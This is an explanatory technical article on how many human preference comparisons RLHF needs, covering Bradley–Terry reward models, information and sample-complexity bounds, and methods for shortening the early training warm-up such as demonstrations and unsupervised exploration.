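# Scaling human preference labelling in reinforcement learning: query efficiency and the burden on human raters

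## How does a system learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks outside games have no score, so a designer has to write a reward function, a formula that turns measurements of the situation into a number. This is often hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express either goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces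 behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system learns its goal from people. Usually, a rater looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Each such question is a comparison (a "query" in many papers), and the rater's recorded answer is a label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to two groups that independently proposed "preference-based" reinforcement learning in 2011.

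### Why a person cannot score every action

In principle, a person could replace the reward function and score each action as it happens. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this seldom works because the learning algorithm would have to wait for every score, people struggle to give numbers consistently, and the effort is too great. The effort alone rules this out for most tasks. Each Atari run in the 2017 experiments lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 timesteps a second. Someone who watched for eight hours every day would need almost four months to see a single run.

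A reward model removes most of that work. It is a second neural network that learns to score behaviour from a small sample labelled by human raters. It generalises from that sample, so the policy can train on experience that no person has looked at.

Raters are asked to compare outputs instead of scoring them because their comparisons are more consistent. Christiano and colleagues found that the difference was large, especially for simulated robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same trouble with text, where people could not make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give a number. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

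### The training loop

The loop that Christiano and colleagues built has three parts.

The policy acts in its environment, and the system records what happens. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score the reward model assigns.

Meanwhile, a program cuts pairs of segments out of the recordings and sends them to a rater. A segment is a short sequence of observations and actions, which the rater sees as a film clip of one to two seconds. The two clips usually begin from different situations because the program cannot reset the environment at will. Raters are instructed to judge only what they see happen. They can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The database stores a weight of 1 on the preferred clip for a clear choice, or 0.5 on each clip for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers.

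In the third part, supervised learning fits the reward model to the labels, and the updated model then provides the reward for the policy.

All of these steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training with the latest reward model even when the rater works at an uneven pace or takes a break. The drawback is that the reward model keeps changing, and the same action may earn a different score an hour later. At the start, there are no labels and the policy is a randomly initialised network. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected 500 comparisons of random behaviour and trained the reward model on them before training the policy. Otherwise, the policy might have irreversibly learned bad behaviour from meaningless scores.

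### From labels to scores

A label records which of two clips was better. It does not record by how much, or which moment in the clip decided the matter. To get from labels to scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the score of segment A, which is the sum of the reward model's scores for each step in it. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

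P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If one divides top and bottom by exp(R(A)), this becomes a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Labels therefore determine only the differences between scores, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard range before passing them to the policy. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one will beat the other.

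Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [w(A) log P(A over B) + w(B) log P(B over A)]

The weights w(A) and w(B) come from the database and are 1 and 0 for a clear choice, or one half each for a tie. In the example, if the rater picks A, as the model predicted, the pair contributes −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the rater picks B, it contributes −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The label changes the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave the answer that the rater did not pick, so picking B changes it almost three times as much as picking A. A label that the model could already predict with near certainty changes the scores very little, which matters when labels are scarce.

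A segment's score is the sum of the scores for its steps, so the network has to learn a score for each step that makes the totals fit the raters' choices. In this way, a judgment about a clip lasting a second and a half provides a reward for every action in it. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

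### Prompts and responses

The same loop works for a language model. The policy is the model that writes the responses, a prompt replaces the game situation, and the rater compares two responses to the same prompt. The formula and the loss stay the same, but the reward model normally scores the whole response once, whereas the Atari version scored each step.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a set of models that follow written instructions. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to those pairs. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to train the fine-tuned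 GPT-3 to write responses that the reward model scored more highly. This step used about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

Unlike the robots' policies, the policy here starts as a model that already writes fluent text, so even the first comparisons are between intelligible responses. Another difference is that training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues used such a penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to the labelled text it was trained on.

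### What the 2017 experiments achieved

Christiano and colleagues made the method known nearly a decade ago. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they used 700 human labels to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward function. They also tested a simulated rater, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on one task, a four-legged robot, where they did better than the simulated ones. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward. The researchers suspect that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also credits behaviour that usually leads up to success.

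Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven games, and the policies learned a good deal on most of them. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

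In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from about 900 labels given in less than an hour. No reward function for this existed beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers later spent two hours writing one by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

These numbers are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while each curve for simulated labels averages three or five runs. The researchers did the labelling for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks, so they knew exactly what to look for.

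### Measuring query efficiency

Query efficiency, which some papers call feedback efficiency, is how good a policy becomes for a given amount of human labelling. Researchers measure that amount in several ways, and the choice of measure can change how efficient a method appears.

The number of labels is the easiest measure to count and the most widely reported. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language models. It plots how often a policy's responses beat those of a fixed baseline as the number of comparisons the policy has learned from grows. Readers can then compare how many labels two methods need to reach the same quality. The rater is also simulated, using a larger reward model trained on real human feedback.

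Human time measures the burden on raters better than the number of comparisons does, because some comparisons take longer than others. Earlier work had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used much shorter clips, so they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Their method therefore looks far less efficient when measured by labels than by time. They also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so the choice of measure can determine which clip length looks best. Labels are also hard to count consistently for text, where one answer may pick the best of four responses or rank nine of them.

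The third measure is the share of the system's experience that people label. Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1%. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep segments make 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the 50 million timesteps of experience. For the backflip, the share is about 1%, with 45 minutes of clips from about 70 hours of simulated experience. The share shows how much work the reward model saves people, but it is a poor basis for comparing methods, because doubling the length of a run with the same labels halves the share without making any label more useful.

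Sample efficiency, which differs from all of these, is how many timesteps of interaction with the environment a policy needs in order to learn. The backflip used few labels but a lot of simulation. Sample efficiency does get confused with query efficiency, as when OpenAI described the 900 labels as evidence of "promising sample efficiency". In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) distinguish the two but argue that they are connected, since a policy that needs a lot of experience to learn can also place a heavy burden on its human teacher.

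### Where the compared behaviour comes from

Each policy has its own visitation distribution, which is how often it reaches each situation or produces each response. A beginner at Pong, for example, misses the ball far more often than a good player. As training changes the policy, it also changes the behaviour available for raters to compare.

Data is on-policy if the current policy produced it, and off-policy if it came from an earlier or different one. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from recent experience, while off-policy algorithms store old experience and reuse it, which reduces the number of interactions needed with the environment. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they cope better with a changing reward model. Lee and colleagues instead used off-policy learning and recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed.

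The distinction also applies to labels. A comparison of two responses from last month's model is off-policy for this month's. Language-model researchers use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that they apply it to preference data from the current family of models, not necessarily from the latest version.

Whether labels are on-policy depends largely on when people give them. In offline labelling, raters finish before the policy starts training. In online labelling, they continue during training, so new comparisons reflect the policy's current behaviour. Asghari and colleagues also define a periodic form, in which the policy is fixed while raters label a large batch of its responses, then retrained on all the labels collected so far. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this form in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* but called it offline. InstructGPT falls between offline and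 online labelling because Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the cycle of labelling and training, but took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

Offline labelling is much simpler to organise because nobody has to coordinate a workforce with a training run. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that it uses expensive human feedback inefficiently because it cannot adapt its questions along the way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected labels only at the start of training.

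## Why does the number of comparisons needed grow?

The Atari games took far more labels than the simulated robots did. Harder tasks need more labels for several reasons, each with different mathematics. A single answer carries little information, and raters are inconsistent, most of all when two items are close. When two items are very unequal, everyone agrees, so the answers give almost no information about the size of the difference. There is also more to learn when the reward depends on more features, longer behaviour or more kinds of task.

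### The one-bit limit

A comparison with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information. Suppose the right reward function is one of 2^b candidates and the rater never makes a mistake. After k comparisons, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, and the learner has no other information. If 2^k is smaller than 2^b, at least two candidates produce the same sequence and the learner cannot tell them apart, so k must be at least b. Finding the right function among about a million candidates (2^20) takes at least 20 answers, and finding it among about a trillion (2^40) takes at least 40.

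Doubling the number of candidates requires only one more answer, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the reward becomes more complex. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as speed or height, and each weight can take one of 16 values. There are then 16^d candidates, and identifying one takes 4d bits. Ten features therefore require at least 40 answers, and a thousand require at least 4,000.

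A learner reaches this minimum only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. If the candidates are equally likely and 90% of them predict the same answer, the question yields 0.47 bits on average; if 99% do, it yields 0.08 bits. The 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking of nine responses also yield less than one bit each on average. They hold at most 18.5 bits in total because nine items have only 362,880 possible orders.

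Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a person who demonstrates a task supplies an action at every step, while a comparison records only a choice between two whole trajectories. He calls this an important limitation in robotics, where data is expensive to collect.

A label can carry at most one bit of information, and real labels seldom carry that much. If a rater chooses by flipping a coin, each label is maximally unpredictable but carries no information about the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) therefore distinguishes a label's entropy (how unpredictable it is) from its information content.

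### Close pairs and noisy answers

Suppose the better of two items wins a single comparison with probability 0.5 + δ, and a learner collects n independent answers and sides with the majority. The majority is wrong only if the better item's share of the votes falls at least δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of this to exp(−2nδ²). If the learner can accept an error with probability α, it can set exp(−2nδ²) equal to α and solve for n:

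n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. If the score gap is 1, the better item wins 73% of the time, so δ = 0.23 and 29 answers are enough. If the better item wins 55% of the time, δ = 0.05 and 600 answers are needed. At 51%, δ = 0.01 and the number rises to 14,979.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of answers, so it overstates how many answers are needed. An exact binomial calculation gives 11 answers instead of 29 in the first case, and a normal approximation gives roughly 270 and 6,800 in the other two. The rate of growth stays the same, though. Xing proves that any learner needs on the order of 1/g² labels to tell a score gap of +g from a gap of −g. For small gaps δ is about g/4, so both results imply that a gap five times smaller takes 25 times as many answers.

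A reward model pools answers from different pairs, so in practice nobody asks the same question 600 times. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simple version of this pooling in one of its proofs. It compares every pair in a set of responses once and scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 5,500 labels, one could compare each of 104 responses with the other 103, and much of the noise would average out. Pooling spreads the labels over many questions, but the total must still be large enough to distinguish responses of similar quality.

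Close items become more common as a policy improves. Early in training, one clip may show a robot upright and the other may show it on the floor. Later both robots walk, and the rater has to judge the gait. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average gap between two of them is then 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. If training removes the bad responses and s falls from 1 to 0.2, the typical gap also shrinks by a factor of five, and ordering a typical pair takes about 25 times as many answers. (The change in behaviour also makes earlier labels less relevant, which is a separate cost.)

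Choosing the worse of two close options does little harm, however, because the learner loses only the gap between them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that preferences are nearly indistinguishable when this gap is close to zero, but proves that, under its conditions, a simple online method's total loss stays bounded however long it runs. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how small a loss matters. If the learner must find every difference larger than ε, that number grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

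A 50–50 split can also mean that raters missed something. A fluent but subtly misleading response may look as good to a hurried reader as a much better one. Xing models this with an attention factor β that multiplies the true gap g, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(β²g²), and halving attention quadruples it. If attention varies from pair to pair, even unlimited labels may not produce the correct ranking. In one example, the majority favours the better item in every pair, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores still rank one item above a better one.

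### Lopsided pairs

Easy comparisons quickly show which item is better, but not by how much, and choosing a good policy often depends on the size of the difference. For example, if a robot can walk faster at a slightly higher risk of falling, whether it should do so depends on how much the extra speed is worth compared with the added risk.

Fisher information measures how much one answer contributes to estimating a quantity, here the score gap g. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the better item wins. The log-probability of the observed answer changes with g at a rate of 1 − p if the better item wins and −p if it loses. Fisher information is the average square of that rate:

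p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If p is the probability that one item beats the other, p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two items are equal. When the gap between their scores is 5, the better item wins 99.3% of the time, so p(1 − p) is about 0.0066. The standard error of the estimated gap after n answers is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)), so the same precision requires about 38 times as many labels at a gap of 5 as at a gap of 0.

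| Score gap | Chance that the better item wins | Answers sufficient to pick the better item (Hoeffding, 5% error) | Information per answer about the gap | Answers needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 14,979 | 0.25 | about 16 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 600 | 0.25 | about 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 0.20 | about 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

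As one of the two counts rises, the other falls. At a gap of 10, the worse item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it does, the labels fit a gap of 20 just as well. With several features, the same factor applies to each pair, multiplied by a term for how much the two items differ in those features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) concludes that an ideal comparison has an uncertain outcome and two items whose features differ greatly.

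### Where the exponential comes from

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential growth in older bounds to a single step in the proofs. The labels let a learner estimate p, the probability that A beats B. The step converts an error in p into an error in the score by dividing it by the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p). An error of 0.001 in p becomes an error of 0.15 in the score when the scores of A and B differ by 5, and of 22 when they differ by 10.

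When the gap g between two trajectories' total rewards is large, the slope of the preference probability shrinks like exp(−g). A worst-case proof uses the largest possible gap, so the number of labels it requires contains a power of exp(r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward any trajectory can earn. Longer trajectories make this worse because total reward is a sum over steps. If every step can earn one point, a 100-step trajectory can earn 100, and exp(100) is about 10^43.

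In the Bradley–Terry model, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7, so exp(r_max) is the odds with which a rater would prefer the best possible behaviour to the worst. Perversely, a more consistent rater, who almost never picks the worse item, makes r_max larger and the bound weaker. Chen and colleagues point out that one response often clearly dominates another, for example when a question has a single correct answer, and the older guarantees are then close to useless.

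### A sample-complexity theorem in full

A sample-complexity theorem states how much data is enough to learn something to a given accuracy. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for an algorithm called REGIME. The algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions, without human input. It then chooses N pairs of policies, each time picking the two whose expected features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs cover poorly, and runs each policy once to produce a trajectory. Raters label all N pairs of trajectories in one batch. The algorithm then fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for it.

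The theorem rests on two assumptions about the reward and the raters. At each step, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows in advance, with weights that may differ from step to step. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the total reward of each trajectory. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of labelled comparisons |
| H | number of steps in a trajectory |
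| d | number of features at each step |
| R | upper limit on the length of a step's feature vector |
| B | upper limit on the length of a step's weight vector |
| r_max | upper limit on a trajectory's total reward |
| κ | largest value of 1/[p(1 − p)] for gaps up to r_max, which equals 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max) |
| λ | a constant, at least 4HR², that stabilises the choice of pairs |
| ε | tolerated shortfall in expected total reward |
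| α | tolerated probability of failure |
| ε′ | tolerated average error in the learned model of the environment |

Suppose ε′ is at most ε / [6BR√(H⁵ d ln N)], and suppose that

N ≥ Õ( λ κ² B² R² H⁴ d² ln(1/α) / ε² )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the policy that REGIME returns earns an expected total reward within ε of the best policy in the class under consideration. (Zhan and colleagues print exp(2r_max) where they introduce κ and exp(r_max) later on. The definition gives the second.)

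The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², as in the noise calculation. Doubling the number of features quadruples it. With λ at its minimum of 4HR², the number also grows as H⁵, where H is the length of behaviour, so doubling H multiplies it by 32 even before r_max changes. Part of the growth with H is a real difficulty, since each answer has to help estimate H separate sets of weights, and part comes from the method of proof. The factor κ² is about 22,600 when r_max is 5 and about 485 million when r_max is 10.

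The size of the environment does not appear in the formula. Zhan and colleagues compare their result with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), whose label count includes an extra term: the number of possible situations squared, times the number of actions, times d. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 10 features, that term is 100 million. REGIME still needs more experience in a larger environment, but it collects this experience in simulation, without a rater. In this setting, the number of human labels therefore grows with the complexity of the reward rather than the size of the environment.

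Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for neural networks. A reward network learns its own features during training, so there is no fixed list of known features and no clear value of d. The proof requires the weights that best fit the labels, but training a network may stop at a worse fit. REGIME also searches all pairs of policies for the most informative pair, which is impractical when each policy is a large network. Raters also do not share a single scoring rule that holds exactly for every pair.

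### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Zhan and colleagues avoid the dependence on r_max by asking raters to compare individual actions. The rater sees one situation and two actions, and judges which is better, assuming the system plays perfectly from then on. The judgement depends on each action's advantage, the reward it gains or loses compared with the best play. Since most mistakes can be repaired, the largest advantage, B_adv, tends to be much smaller than the total reward.

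In a 100-step task that pays one point per step, where a wrong action wastes at most two steps, trajectory scores range up to 100 but advantages stay within 2. Basing κ on advantages instead of trajectory scores lowers it from about 10^43 to 9.5, and the new bound uses this smaller value. The bound requires a separate batch of labels for each of the H steps, but the total number of labels grows as H³ rather than H⁵.

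In exchange, raters have to answer a harder question. They must know how well each action could turn out under ideal play, not just judge what a clip shows. In chess or robotics this may take an expert, and the theorem assumes that the rater's answers reflect those ideal values. The worst case also remains exponential in B_adv, so tasks in which a single error is fatal gain little.

### More tasks and more prompts

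If labels from one task don't help a reward model learn another, each new task adds its full number of labels to the total. The seven Atari games took 38,500 labels in all because each game had its own set.

A language model's prompts overlap to some extent, and Aouad and colleagues give a formula for how much this helps. They assume that response scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that any given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. (This p is unrelated to the probability p used above.) M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels say nothing about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better, on average, than pick the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of many normal draws lies only slightly further above the mean each time the number of draws doubles. The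 result is

gain ≤ s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and K is large, a gain of two standard deviations takes at least 4 comparisons. Gains of three, four and five standard deviations take at least 45, about 1,500 and about 134,000. If only 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt, these numbers rise about a hundredfold. The square root of the logarithm also fits measured curves for language models well, although the labels came from a larger reward model. The independence assumption is strong, because a real reward model can score a response that resembles the labelled ones. The bound also covers only pairs chosen in advance, so a learner that chooses each pair using earlier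 answers might do better.

### Attempts to remove the exponential

Chen and colleagues give the first bound on the number of Bradley–Terry comparisons needed that grows polynomially with the reward range. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares the current policy's responses with those of an opponent. If the opponent is weak, the current policy wins nearly every time and the labels are uninformative. So the algorithm trains a policy against the starting policy, makes the result the new opponent, and repeats this about R_max times, where R_max is the width of the reward range. Each round has to gain only a modest amount, which keeps the reward gaps small enough for the labels to be informative. They prove that when the reward gap to the opponent is at most 1, the shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times the shortfall in the probability of winning.

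The resulting label count grows as d R_max⁷/ε². This improves on exponential growth when R_max is large, but R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21, so the new formula can give a larger count for moderate ranges. The proof also assumes that the preference probability itself is a linear function of known features.

Other recent work bounds regret, the total shortfall from not choosing the best option in every round. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds T, the average shortfall falls as 1/√T, and reaching an average shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Many earlier bounds multiplied the whole expression by κ. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) moves κ into a separate term that grows more slowly. A learner that does well soon compares near-best options with each other, and answers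 are most informative when the gap between options is close to zero, as it is for these. The paper concludes that comparisons are as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

That conclusion applies to the long run. With scores between −5 and 5, κ is still over 22,000, and a project with a few thousand labels may never get past the early phase, when the κ term dominates. The result also applies only to single choices, not to sequences of actions.

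A third line of work changes the goal. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) measures regret against the best policy under the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. The shortfall then depends on the squared error in the estimated scores, which falls as 1/T. Regret therefore grows only with powers of log T, and the number of labels needed grows as roughly 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The paper's bound also drops a measure of the reward class's complexity that appeared in an earlier bound, in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025).

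Both bounds still contain a factor of exp(2η), where η is large when the penalty is weak. This factor is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5. Wang and colleagues also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the better option in any pair is preferred at most about 73% of the time, and the problem with large reward gaps cannot arise in their analysis.

### Do the bounds predict real label counts?

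The theorem for whole trajectories requires far more labels than the Atari experiments used. The Atari clips were 25 steps long. For a task of that length, with 10 features per step, a total reward of at most 1, R = B = 1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 30 trillion labels, even without the hidden constants. If each of the 250 weights has 16 possible values, the one-bit limit for the same problem is 1,000 labels. Each Atari game took 5,500 labels, which is far closer to the one-bit limit.

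The upper bound has to hold even for the hardest reward function, the least informative pairs and a policy that depends on every weight. Real tasks are rarely like that. A policy only needs a reward function that ranks its available behaviours correctly, and many different functions do. In practice, more than one setting of the network's weights must be good enough, because 5,500 two-way answers hold at most 5,500 bits, far too few to single out one setting of a network with, say, 100,000 weights.

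Removing the exponential term from a bound has also made little practical difference so far. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO, whose bound is not exponential, reached a win rate of 73.3%. XPO, an exploration method with an exponential bound, reached 73.0%, and a standard method with no deliberate exploration reached 72.4%.

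Another of their experiments gave somewhat more support to the reasoning behind the bounds. They compared training on two responses from the current policy with training on one current response and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% with two current responses and 89.4% with the mixed pair. They also report a much larger difference in average reward, again in favour of two current responses, but their table shows the opposite for the third round. The main results suggest that the two entries were swapped.

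## Why is feedback on an untrained policy worth so little?

A comparison is informative only if the two clips differ in a way that matters for the task, and at the start of training they often don't. A new policy for a simulated robot picks its actions more or less at random, so the robot twitches and falls over. A rater who wants it to walk has to choose between two clips of a robot on the floor, and that choice uses up a label like any other. The warm-up is this early period, when behaviour is too poor or too uniform for comparisons to be very informative.

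Lee and colleagues point out that a random policy reaches few situations and that its movements are too incoherent for people to judge easily. It therefore takes many labels to get the first signs of progress. Some tasks also have several early stages like this. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has to move a block. Nobody can judge where the arm puts the block until it has learned to grasp one.

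### Poor coverage and few bits per hour

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, name two problems with learning from comparisons alone. First, a policy that explores at random has poor coverage and produces clips that look alike, so the rater's comparisons give it little information. Second, a person answering comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

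A two-way answer carries at most one bit, so at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a rater could supply at most 750 bits an hour. A random policy yields much less because its clips rarely earn points. Suppose 1% of them do. In 98% of randomly chosen pairs, neither clip would earn points and the rater could only call a tie, from which the reward model learns only that the two clips are worth the same. A rater would take 40 minutes to label 500 pairs, and about ten of those labels would separate a better clip from a worse one.

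Rewards are rare in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and a large share of the pairs of clips were ties because neither clip contained a reward. Without demonstrations, the policies made no progress in either game, even with 6,800 labels. In a third game, Hero, extra labels brought no benefit.

### Following an untrained reward model

The reward model also starts out untrained. If the policy settles into behaviour that happens to score well, it stops producing the varied clips needed to correct the scores. The 500 labels that Christiano and colleagues collected beforehand reduced this risk, but they covered only random play.

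Kaufmann and colleagues describe a less demanding precaution by Verma and Kambhampati (2023), who train the reward model to score all trajectories in an initial set nearly the same. This keeps the reward from steering the policy toward a false goal, but it also leaves the policy without guidance.

Raters can also mislead a weak policy by trying to help it. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors for some of their runs and found that the contractors favoured clips in which the player seemed to explore in a particular direction. The resulting reward model had "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died. The game has no penalty for death, and the policy became passive.

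### Demonstrations

The most direct way to shorten the warm-up is to show the policy what to do. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings by an expert game tester, who had played between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. Training with the full set of labels went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the tester. One term in its loss pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above the value of every other action by a fixed margin.
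2. The policy plays, and a rater labels 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. In some runs, a program adds 1,000 labels without human work. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better.
4. The reward model trains on these labels. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, now with scores from the reward model.
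5. The usual loop begins, and the rater supplies another 6,300 labels over 50 million steps.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the labels. Most runs used a simulated rater that had access to the game's true score.

They report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The clearest case is Qbert, where a policy trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. They estimate human time by adding the hours spent playing to the hours needed for labelling. By this estimate, the 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the Qbert demonstrations and the 1,100 labels together take just under three. The estimate leaves out the time the tester needed to become good at the game.

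Even a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, usually a single episode, often improved performance significantly. But imitation alone was a poor substitute for labels, since about 1,000 comparisons were enough to outperform it in seven of the nine games.

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, but made no significant difference in most of the other games. They did harm in Enduro, where the tester averaged 641 points and policies trained on 6,800 labels without demonstrations reached about 1,600. In Breakout, the tester never used the winning tactic of tunnelling behind the wall, so the automatic labels trained the reward model to give weaker play higher rewards. Ibarz and colleagues found that phasing out the imitation term during training helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy still needed the tester's example.

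Demonstrations also have to match what the policy sees. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen so that the policy could not read it. When they accidentally blanked it out slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations, scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

Some tasks can't be demonstrated because people don't know how to perform them, but a rater only has to recognise a good result. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, though almost anyone can tell which of two attempts came closer. Lee and colleagues called demonstrations "notoriously hard to procure" and looked for a way to start training without them.

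### Unsupervised exploration

In PEBBLE, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, the policy first explores without any human input. Its only goal is to reach as many different situations as possible. The formal measure of this variety is the entropy of the situations it visits:

H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability density of situation s under the policy's visitation distribution. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its time over many situations and low when it keeps returning to a few. For a robot with dozens of continuous measurements, nobody can compute p(s) exactly, so PEBBLE estimates how crowded each region is from the distance between stored situations. The reward for reaching situation s is

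r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest situation among those that the policy has already visited. If that neighbour is at a distance of 2, the reward is about 0.69. If it is at a distance of 0.1, the reward is about −2.3. The policy therefore earns more for going somewhere new. PEBBLE also divides the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation to keep them on a stable scale.

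This phase lasts 10,000 steps, or roughly ten episodes of the locomotion tasks, and the rater sees the first clips only after it ends. The phase requires some simulation but no human time.

Lee and colleagues tested the contribution of exploration on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a four-legged robot must walk, using 1,400 labels from a simulated rater and ten runs per condition. Recalculating old rewards, the other main part of PEBBLE, gave a large improvement on its own. Adding exploration made the policy learn faster and reach higher final performance. They suggest that more varied clips gave the reward model a better shape.

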